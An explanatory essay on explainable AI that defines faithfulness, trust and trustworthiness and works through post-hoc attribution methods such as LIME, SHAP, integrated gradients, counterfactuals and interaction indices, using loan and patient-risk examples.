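# Explaining a deep network's decisions to judge whether it can be trusted, before and after deployment

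## What is being explained, and what trustworthiness means

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that studies how to explain why an automated system gave a particular answer. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, traces an earlier burst of work to the expert systems of three decades before, which were programs that applied hand-written rules. He attributes the revival to evidence that people were not using AI applications because of ethical concerns or a lack of trust. Researchers hoped that users who understood a system better would trust it more. The European Union's data protection regulation added legal pressure by giving people a right to contest certain automated decisions about them.

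A deep neural network's decisions are hard to explain. Its owner can inspect every number in the network and still be unable to say why it refused a particular person a loan.

### A function with every weight on view

A deep network is a mathematical function. It takes a list of numbers *x* that describes a case, multiplies them by a table of learned numbers, the weights, and adds up the products. Each sum then goes through a simple non-linear step, which might replace every negative sum with zero, and the results go on to the next layer, which repeats the procedure with weights of its own. With two layers, and leaving out some constants, the function is

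f(x) = W₂ · g(W₁ · x)

where W₁ and W₂ are the tables of weights and g is the non-linear step. Nobody chooses the weights by hand. A training algorithm adjusts them over many past cases until the outputs come close to the known answers.

A bank that scores loan applications with such a network can recompute any refusal exactly. If it used a linear formula, an extra $1,000 of income would add the same number of points to every application, and a clerk could read that number from the formula. The step g prevents this in the network, because whether a unit passes on its sum or outputs zero depends on the whole application. A weight on income may therefore count in one case and drop out in the next. After several layers, the effect of income depends on the debts, the job and everything else in the application.

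Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, calls a system of this kind tractable but not intelligible. It is a "mathematical glass box" because every operation can be calculated, yet a person can't disentangle how the many inputs interact to produce the output. A long list of rules is tedious, but a patient reader can check it rule by rule. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the analogy of a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will but still lacked a theory. On their account, an explanation must be shorter than the full record and still let a person predict what the system will do. Even designers with full access to the learning process may not understand how the network learns, according to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026).

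Recent experiments have tested this directly by giving raw weights to language models. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, write out the weights of a small network that plays the computer game Breakout. Two language models then translated those weights back into an ordinary program without running the network, and the program chose the same move in all 49,189 game positions that the team checked. But that network was already close to a program, with only about 4% of its weights different from zero. Astra did less well on networks that the team trained in the usual way on three small games of its own. It recovered where things appear on the board but mostly missed how the games work. In a whack-a-mole game, for example, it concluded that the player scores by stepping on a mole, when the player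 actually has to strike.

The work was a three-day sprint on small networks with few runs, so its results are preliminary. *Weight Oracles* (2026) is consistent with them. In that study, a language model learned to simulate a toy network from its weights only when the researchers broke the computation into explicit steps. The model had all the weights from the start but could not chain the operations together without those steps.

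### One refused loan

Suppose the bank's network refuses a loan to a woman who missed a card payment last year and started a new job two months ago. We can use her case to define most of the terms.

The refusal is a *decision*, a word Miller uses for any output of an AI system. A credit score, a diagnosis and a car's braking are also decisions. A *factor* is anything that influenced the decision, such as the missed payment or a quantity inside the network that rises when an applicant's income looks unsteady.

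An *interaction* is the part of a joint effect that is left after subtracting the separate effects. Say that the network would give her 80 points with neither blemish, 75 with only the missed payment, 75 with only the new job, and 50 with both. Each blemish alone costs 5 points and the two together cost 30, so the interaction accounts for 20:

f(both) − f(payment) − f(job) + f(neither) = 50 − 75 − 75 + 80 = −20

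Most of her lost points belong to neither factor alone. Methods that give each factor a single share must still assign those 20 points, and they do so differently.

A *local explanation* accounts for one decision, for example that her score fell mainly because a missed payment coincided with a new job. A *global explanation* accounts for the model's behaviour as a whole, for example that missed payments lower applicants' scores far more during the first year in a job. Either can be a *post-hoc explanation*, meaning that a separate method produces it after the model is trained, as when the bank runs a second program that varies her details and records how the score changes. An *interpretable model* is one whose actual computation a person can follow, so it needs no second program. The bank could have used a one-page scorecard that subtracts fixed points for each problem in an applicant's record,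 and refused anyone who scored below 60.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define *faithfulness* as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's real reasoning process, and *plausibility* as how convincing it is to people. If the bank tells the woman that her income was too low and she believes it, the explanation is plausible, but it is unfaithful if no change in her income would have changed the score. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive explanation and mistakes that explanation for the model's reasoning.

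They conclude that people cannot measure faithfulness by looking at explanations and rating them, since a person who could tell a true account from a false one would already understand the model. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses something, and they propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard, under which an explanation must match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. The field has not settled on a measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which different indirect tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

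### Why it happened, and whether it was right

Even if the bank has a perfectly faithful account of the refusal, the woman can still ask whether the refusal was right. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) describes the legal distinction between an explanation, which gives the main factors that led to a decision, and a justification, which also gives the reasons the decision is right and just. To justify the refusal, the bank would have to show that people in her position default more often, that the law lets a lender count a new job against her, and perhaps that doing so is fair. The bank cannot establish any of this by analyzing the network alone.

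McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), a University of York group that includes specialists in the safety of critical software, favour explanation methods. But in *Artificial intelligence explainability* they state that these methods describe how a prediction came about and do not justify it. A method may show that a feature carries a large weight, but the feature has that weight because it helped to produce accurate results in training. Whether it ought to count is a question for the people who chose the data and set the criteria of success, and they are accountable for that choice.

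Zerilli gives explanations a larger role. He argues that a brief explanation, if it is accurate enough to predict what the system will do in other cases, often gives a person what they need to judge whether a decision was justified. His example is a risk tool that links a defendant's Hispanic heritage with high criminality. Once the defendant knows this, he has legal grounds to challenge the score. This doesn't really contradict the York view, because the defendant needs both the explanation and a legal norm that does not come from the tool. Zerilli himself says that the assessor must already know the standards of the field.

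*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. A network can refuse a loan to a borrower who would have defaulted, while the bank gives her false reasons for the refusal. The bank can also give a true explanation of a bad refusal, which is the useful case for anyone looking for errors.

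### Trust and trustworthiness

Whether an AI deserves people's trust is a separate question from whether explanations increase that trust, as was hoped early on. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) treats trust as an attitude of the person, who accepts a risk in the belief that the system will keep some commitment, and trustworthiness as the system's ability to keep that commitment, so either can exist without the other.

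A system is trustworthy only with respect to particular commitments and uses. The loan network might meet a commitment to overall accuracy but not one to treat men and women alike, or it might meet both for salaried applicants and neither for the self-employed. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) therefore describes a system by a profile of explicit commitments, such as predictive performance, fairness and technical reliability. The practical question is whether people should rely on a system for a given use.

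Jacovi and Miller call trust in a model warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. Their test is to measure how much people trust a model, make the model worse or better, and measure again. If trust doesn't change, something other than trustworthiness was causing it. Their example is a polished interface, which often comes with a good model because both take money, but which would reassure users just as much if the model failed. A plausible explanation can also produce trust that doesn't depend on the model's quality. A good explanation should sometimes lower trust, and Jacovi and Miller count justified distrust of a bad system among the field's proper goals.

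They see two sources of warranted trust. A patient may trust a doctor who gives reasons that the patient can follow and finds sound, or a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. A model's record warrants trust only if the evaluation behind it resembles the cases that the model will handle in use. Seeing the model's reasoning, however simple, doesn't help a user who has no idea what good reasoning in the field looks like.

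### Who asks, and when

McDermid and colleagues classify explanations by whether they come before, with or after a prediction. Different people need explanations at each point, to make different choices.

| When | Who asks | What they must decide | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Regulator or developer | Whether to approve or release the system | Global |
| With a decision | Clinician or other expert user | Whether to act on this output | Local, with a global one as background |
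| After a decision | Person affected | Whether to challenge it, and on what grounds | Local |
| After an accident | Investigator | What caused it and how to prevent another | Local and global |

People can assess a network with foresight, before it is used, or with hindsight, after a disputed decision or an accident. A clinician's assessment falls between the two, because the system is already in service but its output has not yet harmed the patient.

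The row for the affected person simplifies when that person needs an explanation. McDermid and colleagues' summary says at the moment of the decision, while their discussion of challenges asks for an explanation afterwards. Both make sense, because a refused applicant wants to know why immediately, and her lawyer may need a fuller explanation months later, including a global one if the complaint is of systematic bias. When an explanation is useful also depends on the setting. McDermid and colleagues doubt that the driver of a highly automated car could do much with explanations while it is moving, though investigators could use them after a crash.

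The burden of proof also shifts when someone challenges a decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) point out that developers and authorities have to show that a model is reliable before they use it on a whole population, and that they do so with its track record, which takes statistical expertise. In a challenge, the affected person has to find the error in a single decision, usually without that expertise. Huang and Grote also distinguish contesting a past decision from getting a better one next time. If a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with $5,000 more income, she learns what to aim for but not whether the refusal was a mistake.

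Researchers disagree about how best to serve all these people. McDermid and colleagues would use post-hoc methods to explain the trained network from outside, as part of the case for its safety. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would have developers build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead. The ethicist Alex John London, whose argument *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) recounts, would rely on proven results, as doctors did when they prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favor mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers look inside the network for the algorithm it has learned.

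## How post-hoc methods compute the factors and their interplay

Post-hoc methods explain a trained network by working back from a decision to its factors. McDermid and colleagues separate model-agnostic methods, which work on any kind of model, from model-specific ones, which depend on the type of model. An auditor who can only send cases to a hospital's network and read the answers has to use a model-agnostic method. The hospital's own engineers can also use the network's weights, which often means much less computation.

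Most post-hoc methods produce an attribution. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods share one form:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 when factor i is present and 0 when it is absent, φᵢ is that factor's share of the decision, and φ₀ is the output when every factor is absent. The formula has no term for interactions, so their effects are included in the individual factors' shares. Methods differ in how they divide these effects among the factors and in how they define "absent".

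### Two models of a patient's risk

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two networks that estimate a patient's risk of deteriorating overnight. Two factors matter, a fast heart rate and low blood pressure, and an alarm sounds when the estimated risk reaches 0.35.

| Patient's signs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fast heart rate only | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Low blood pressure only | 0.3 | 0.5 |
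| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both models give 0.8 to a patient with both signs, and this is the decision to explain. In Model A the two signs interact strongly, since 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. In Model B the same sum is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0, so each sign adds a fixed amount whether or not the other is present.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour around a single case. Their method is called LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, and it works as follows:

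1. Divide the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Remove random selections of these parts, for instance by greying out patches, and run the network on each altered case.
3. Weight each altered case by how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the network's outputs, using only a few of the parts.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

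Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the altered cases z, and f is the network. D is the distance between z and the original case x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω penalises complicated explanations. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of parts at K, pick them with a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and compute the final coefficients by least squares.

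If Model A's four possible inputs count equally, LIME gives heart rate a coefficient of 0.3 and blood pressure 0.4, and the fitted model misses each output by 0.1. If closer cases count more, with a weight of 1 for the patient herself, 1/2 for each case with one sign removed and 1/5 for the case with neither sign, the coefficients rise to 0.38 and 0.48. As σ shrinks further, they approach 0.5 and 0.6, which are the drops in risk from removing one sign while the other stays. A linear model fits Model B's outputs exactly, so LIME gives coefficients of 0.3 and 0.4 at any σ. Whether LIME can tell the two models apart therefore depends on σ, which the user chooses.

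Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the sampled cases and showing the user the result. This helps, but a good fit can still mislead. The equal-weight fit accounts for 86% of the variation in Model A's outputs, yet for a patient with only low blood pressure, Model A's output is 0.3 and the fit's is 0.4, which is above the alarm threshold.

The choice of parts limits LIME as well. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No selection of patches can explain that label, because the tone covers the whole picture. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the scale of the output also matters. LIME can fit log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of probabilities p, but then the coefficients no longer measure changes in probability. The interaction also depends on the scale, so Model B has none in probabilities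 but one of about −0.4 in log-odds.

LIME uses only the model's outputs, but it needs many of them. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from Inception, an image network of that period, took about ten minutes.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the values that bear his name in 1953, as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. To apply them here, imagine that the patient's signs appear one at a time. If the fast heart rate comes first, it raises Model A's risk from 0.1 to 0.2, and the low blood pressure then raises it to 0.8. In the opposite order, the blood pressure raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.3 and the heart rate raises it from 0.3 to 0.8. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over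 all orders:

- Heart rate: ½ × (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.3
- Blood pressure: ½ × (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.4

The two shares add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.8. Each sign gets the effect it has on its own (0.1 or 0.2) plus half of the 0.4 interaction. For n factors the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S of the other factors, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the model's output when only the factors in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

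Lundberg and Lee, who named their version SHAP, proved that Shapley values are the only additive attribution with three properties: the shares add up to the output, a missing factor gets nothing, and a factor's share never falls when the model changes so that the factor contributes at least as much in every combination. The theorem assumes a definition of v, the output with factors missing. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) judge that the choice of this definition is often the most consequential one.

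A network usually cannot run with an input missing, so the method has to replace it. Suppose half of the hospital's patients have both signs and half have neither. One option is to average over the patients who share the known sign. Everyone with a fast heart rate also has low blood pressure, so learning either sign raises the expected risk from 0.45 to 0.8, and each sign's share is 0.175. The other option is to take the missing sign from a randomly chosen patient, regardless of the known sign. Model A's shares are then 0.15 and 0.20.

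Researchers disagree about which option is better. Averaging over similar patients can credit a factor the model ignores if it accompanies one the model uses. Random filling avoids this, but it runs the model on patients who have one sign without the other. Such patients never occur in this hospital, and the model may behave erratically on them. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the average over similar patients, but their main algorithms assume that the factors are independent, which in practice means random filling.

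The number of combinations doubles with every factor, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact computation at about 20 factors. Beyond that, Lundberg and Lee's *Kernel SHAP* samples some of the combinations and fits a linear model, as LIME does, but with particular weights:

π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

Here k is the number of factors present and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. When k is 0 or n, the weight is infinite, so the linear model must match the network exactly when no factors are present and when all of them are. For Model A, it must therefore output 0.1 with no factors and 0.8 with both. The best fit for the two cases with one factor is 0.4 and 0.5. These are Model B's outputs, so Kernel SHAP in effect explains Model A by replacing it with Model B.

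Faster versions use the structure of the model. *Tree SHAP* computes exact values for ensembles of decision trees in time that grows with the size of the trees instead of the number of combinations. *Deep SHAP* approximates the values for neural networks by building on DeepLIFT, described below.

### The same attribution for two different behaviours

Model B's Shapley values are also 0.3 and 0.4, because each sign adds the same amount in either order. For a patient with both signs, a doctor therefore sees the same explanation from either model: 0.1 to start with, 0.3 for the heart rate and 0.4 for the blood pressure. The doctor cannot tell from this that the models treat patients with only one sign differently. Model B predicts a risk of 0.4 or 0.5 for these patients and sounds the alarm, while Model A predicts 0.2 or 0.3 and does not. Any model that gives 0.1 with neither sign and 0.8 with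 both will have these Shapley values, as long as its risk for low blood pressure alone is 0.1 higher than its risk for a fast heart rate alone.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a much more general result in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They take all the models of some type that would give the same decision on a case, and discard those that would have a different explanation. An explanation counts as informative only if the remaining set is less complex than the original set. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well a set of functions can fit random noise. The attribution above rules out some models, but that alone is not enough to meet this standard.

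Günther and colleagues show that SHAP explanations are not informative if the model could be any decision tree. Gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each input, are not informative if the model could be any differentiable function. An explanation can become informative if the developer guarantees something about the model, for example that the tree is shallow or that the output never changes abruptly. A guarantee that the explanation holds for a whole region around the case also helps. These theorems cover everything a class of models could do, and a particular trained network may be much simpler than its class allows. The person who receives the explanation usually has no way to know that, so they want developers to disclose it.

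### Integrated gradients

With access to the network itself, it is possible to compute gradients directly, and standard software gets them all in one backward pass. To use them in the example, suppose that each sign can take any strength between 0 and 1 and that Model A computes

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.1 + 0.1x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.4x₁x₂

which matches the table at the four corners. For the patient with both signs at full strength, the gradients are 0.5 and 0.6. They add up to 1.1, although the risk rose by only 0.7.

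Gradients can also miss a factor entirely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for an output that it alone produced. Their solution, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual case x and averages the gradients on the way:

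IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. For Model A, starting from a patient with neither sign, both signs have strength α along the way. The gradient is 0.1 + 0.4α for the heart rate, which averages 0.3, and 0.2 + 0.4α for the blood pressure, which averages 0.4. The shares always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 runs of the network are enough.

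Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree in this example, but not in general. The function min(x₁, x₂) returns the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values assign half of the output to each number. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective.

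The straight line is also a choice, and other paths give different shares. If the path through Model A raises the heart rate first and the blood pressure second, heart rate gets 0.1 and blood pressure gets 0.6. The reverse order gives them 0.5 and 0.2. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, a property called symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it offers new sets of assumptions under which the method is unique. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) points out that other paths keep the remaining properties, including completeness, and may lose only symmetry. None of this makes the straight line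 wrong, but the symmetry argument supports it only if the user has a reason to care about symmetry.

### What the baseline changes

So far the baseline has been a patient with neither sign. Suppose instead that this patient has had a fast heart rate for years, and her doctor wants to know why the alarm sounded today. The sensible baseline is then "fast heart rate only", where Model A gives 0.2. The heart rate is the same in the baseline and the actual case, so its share is 0, and the blood pressure gets the whole 0.6 increase. Changing only the baseline has changed the attribution from 0.3 and 0.4 to 0 and 0.6. Shapley values with this baseline give the same answer.

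Both attributions are correct, because they compare the patient with different people. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the function x₁x₂, where changing the baseline changes the attributions from one half each to 0 and 1. An attribution is therefore incomplete without its baseline. A second baseline can also separate models that the first could not. With "fast heart rate only" as the baseline, blood pressure gets 0.6 in Model A but 0.4 in Model B.

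For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture as the baseline x′, since the network's score on it should be close to zero. But integrated gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for a black pixel, so that pixel always gets a share of zero, even if the network relies on it to recognise a dark lesion. Sarpong and Commey list several alternatives, including a blurred copy of the picture, the average training image (uniform grey for ImageNet, a large photograph collection) and an average over many real images. Each defines "absent" differently, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one.

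### DeepLIFT and relevance propagation

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation save time by using the network's internals. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduces DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation on the actual case with its activation on a reference input, then propagates the differences from the output to the inputs in a single backward pass. Because DeepLIFT uses these differences rather than gradients, it can assign importance to an input even where the gradient is zero.

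Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output score backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit receives a share based on how much it contributed to the units above it, and the total stays the same at every layer. Lundberg and Lee note that the method is equivalent to DeepLIFT with every reference activation set to zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues object, with an example, that both methods can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless list both methods as free of this problem under their standard rules. One valid counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, so the objection stands unless someone finds a mistake in the example. The objection matters to anyone who thinks an attribution should depend only on what the network does, but may not matter to someone who wants to know how this particular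 network arrived at its answer.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would change the decision. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed the method in 2017 with people affected by automated decisions in mind. For the patient's alarm, the search is for

the input z that minimises D(x, z), subject to f(z) < 0.35

where D again measures distance from the actual case x. If D counts the signs that differ, Model A has two answers. Without the fast heart rate the risk is 0.3, and without the low blood pressure it is 0.2, so either change silences the alarm. In Model B neither change is enough, because the risk stays at 0.5 or 0.4, and only removing both signs brings it below the threshold. Counterfactuals therefore separate the two models, which Shapley values could not do with the original baseline. They are less informative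 about size. A model that gave 0.34 for either sign alone would have the same counterfactuals as Model A.

There may be more than one answer, as Model A shows, so somebody has to choose which to report. They also have to define the distance, for example how many points of blood pressure equal ten heartbeats per minute, and rule out changes that make no sense, such as a lower age. For images, the nearest input with a different outcome can be useless as an explanation. McDermid and colleagues mention image systems that misclassify an object when noise too faint for a person to see is added. In such a system, the nearest counterfactual may look identical to the original.

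A program can search using only the model's outputs, trying single changes, then pairs and so on, but the number of combinations grows as fast as it does for Shapley values. Gradients can speed up the search when the inputs are continuous.

The table compares what these methods need and what they return for Model A. For methods that use a baseline, the baseline is a patient who has neither sign.

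| Method | Access to the model | What the user must choose | Runs per explanation | Result for Model A (heart rate, blood pressure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs only | Parts, how to remove them, σ, number of parts to keep | Often thousands | From 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.6, depending on σ |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs only | Baseline or reference cases | 2ⁿ if exact, fewer with sampling | 0.3 and 0.4 |
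| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Baseline and path | 20 to 300 | 0.3 and 0.4 |
| DeepLIFT, relevance propagation | Weights and activations | Reference or propagation rule | One backward pass | Depends on the network's layers |
| Counterfactual search | Outputs, with gradients as a help | Distance and permitted changes | Depends on the search | Remove either sign |

### Reporting the interaction itself

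Model A and Model B look alike because the additive form hides the interaction inside the single shares. An obvious remedy is to report it separately. The Shapley interaction index does this for a pair of factors i and j:

Iᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

The second bracket is the familiar interaction formula, and the sum averages it over every group S of the other factors. With only two factors, S is empty, so the index is 0.4 for Model A and 0 for Model B. Subtracting half the index from each Shapley value leaves the effect of each sign alone. Model A's explanation becomes 0.1 for the heart rate, 0.2 for the blood pressure and 0.4 for the combination, while Model B's stays at 0.3 and 0.4, with 0 for the combination. The doctor can now see that Model A's output depends mainly on the two signs together. *Robustness and Usefulness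 in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes how Tree SHAP estimates this index for models made of decision trees.

*Integrated Hessians* extends integrated gradients in a similar way. It applies the method first to the model and then to each factor's share, to find how much of that share depends on the other factor. For Model A, the first pass gives the heart rate a share of 0.1x₁ + 0.2x₁x₂. The second pass assigns 0.2 of that share to the heart rate itself and 0.1 to the blood pressure. The same steps for the blood pressure's share assign 0.3 to the blood pressure itself and 0.1 to the heart rate. Adding the two values of 0.1 gives a total of 0.2 for the combination.

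The Integrated Hessians score is half the 0.4 that the Shapley interaction index gives, though both methods give zero for Model B. They agree on whether the factors interact but not on how strongly, because Integrated Hessians assigns part of the joint effect to the single factors. The Shapley-Taylor index also gives 0.4. Sarpong and Commey describe Shapley-Taylor as a sampled approximation of Integrated Hessians, which is hard to reconcile with these scores. A user who compares interaction scores from two tools should first check that both compute the same index.

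### Interactions in long texts

Two factors have only one possible interaction, but a text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs, about 166 million groups of three and more than 8 trillion groups of five. In a text of n words, the number of groups with at most d words grows roughly as nᵈ. If groups of any size count, there are 2ⁿ of them, and each extra word doubles the total. Without further assumptions, estimating a separate effect for every group takes as many runs of the model as there are groups. According to *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), earlier interaction methods could handle only about 20 inputs.

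The meaning of a sentence depends on how its words interact. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress." A method that scores single words gives "never" and "fails" positive scores, although each word alone would suggest a negative review and only the double negative is positive.

SPEX makes the search feasible by assuming that the effects are *sparse*, meaning that almost all of the possible groups have practically no influence, and that the few influential groups are small. It writes the model's output as a sum over groups T of words:

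f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T)

S is the set of words left in the text, and the other words are masked. Each group T has a coefficient F(T), which is added if an even number of the group's words are left and subtracted if the number is odd. This is a Fourier transform for inputs that are either present or absent. For Model A, the coefficients are 0.35 for the empty group, −0.15 and −0.2 for the single signs, and 0.1 for the pair. For Model B, they are 0.45, −0.15, −0.2 and 0. The coefficients for the single signs are the same in both models, as the Shapley values were, but the coefficient for the pair differs.

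Finding four coefficients takes four outputs, so the transform doesn't reduce the number of model runs here. It can do so for long inputs if nearly all the coefficients are close to zero. SPEX chooses which words to mask so that the coefficients fall into a few hundred bins, and it can measure only the total in each bin. Because large coefficients are rare, many bins contain just one large coefficient. To identify the group of words that coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the runs with shifted masks, which flip the coefficient's sign in a pattern that depends on the group. These patterns form the same kind of code that engineers use to recover messages from a noisy channel. Once SPEX has identified some groups, it updates its estimates for the other bins and tries again.

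The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so long texts need only slightly more runs than short ones. But the fixed part of that number is large. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, put it at about 20,000 runs for an input with 100 parts and interactions of up to five.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. For each input, they masked words or sentences at random 10,000 times and measured how well the explanation predicted the model's outputs. They call this measure faithfulness and report that SPEX scored about 20% higher on it than methods that score single words. The measure only checks outputs on texts with pieces missing, so it doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful to what the model computed. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was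 among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time on an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is moving *away* from the five people. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two appearances of the word "trolley". SPEX found a joint effect of both appearances together with "pulling" and "lever". This is consistent with the model answering the famous version of the puzzle, but does not prove it. A developer could test this suspicion, for instance by rewording the mention of the lever.

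Butler and colleagues reduced the computation about tenfold with a second assumption. They observed that influential large groups usually contain influential smaller ones, so if three words matter together, some pair of them probably does too. Their method, ProxySPEX, runs the language model on randomly masked inputs and trains an ensemble of small decision trees to predict its outputs. Trees suit this pattern because they grow by adding one factor at a time to those already found. ProxySPEX then extracts the interactions from the trees, which takes little computation. Across four datasets, its explanations predicted the language model's outputs on masked inputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear model did.

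The evidence for this second assumption comes from 20 samples from two tasks, where more than 80% of the relevant smaller groups were also influential. The assumption would fail if, for example, a model gave a risk of 0.8 with exactly one of two signs and 0.1 with neither or both. The pair would have a large coefficient but each single sign would have a coefficient of zero, so a tree that looks for one useful factor at a time would find no useful first split. Kang and colleagues also warn that SPEX can fail when the effects are not sparse. The language models in the two benchmarks had at most 8 billion parameters, and neither team tested whether interactions stay sparse in much larger ones. Even when the assumptions hold, the explanation can be long. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 coefficients per input to match the accuracy of the full set, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that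 reading such interactions by hand is slow.

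## The case for explaining a trained network's decisions

Defenders of post-hoc explanations usually start from a weakness of testing. Developers normally collect one dataset, train a model on most of it and measure accuracy on the rest. The dataset may contain a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer there but not once the model is in use. A model that relies on the shortcut will score as well on the test cases as one that has learned what its designers intended.

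In the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, for example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether messages from internet discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism. It was right on 94% of the test messages, but LIME gave large weights to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57%, while guessing would have given about 50%.

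A larger test set from the same discussion groups would not have exposed the problem, because those messages have the same headers. The web pages did, but somebody first had to think of collecting them. The explanation pointed to the fault and required only data the researchers already had.

### Two networks for the same patients

McDermid and colleagues apply this argument to intensive care, where doctors must judge when a patient is ready to be weaned from a ventilator. They trained two neural networks on the records of 1,839 hospital admissions to predict readiness in the next hour, then tuned them on another 229 admissions and tested them on another 231. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across its input, was right 86.5% of the time, and the other, which they call a deep neural network, was right 87.1%.

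They also measured how often each network would rank a randomly chosen ready patient above a randomly chosen unready one. The convolutional network scored 0.94 and the other network 0.93, where guessing would score 0.5. The test results therefore gave a hospital almost no reason to prefer either network.

DeepLIFT took a minute or two on a modest computer and gave different attributions for the two networks. Both relied heavily on a score for how alert the patient was. In the convolutional network, age, gender and ethnicity had almost no importance, while the depth of the patient's breaths and the ventilator's mode of operation mattered more, as they would to a doctor. The other network gave more weight to age and gender.

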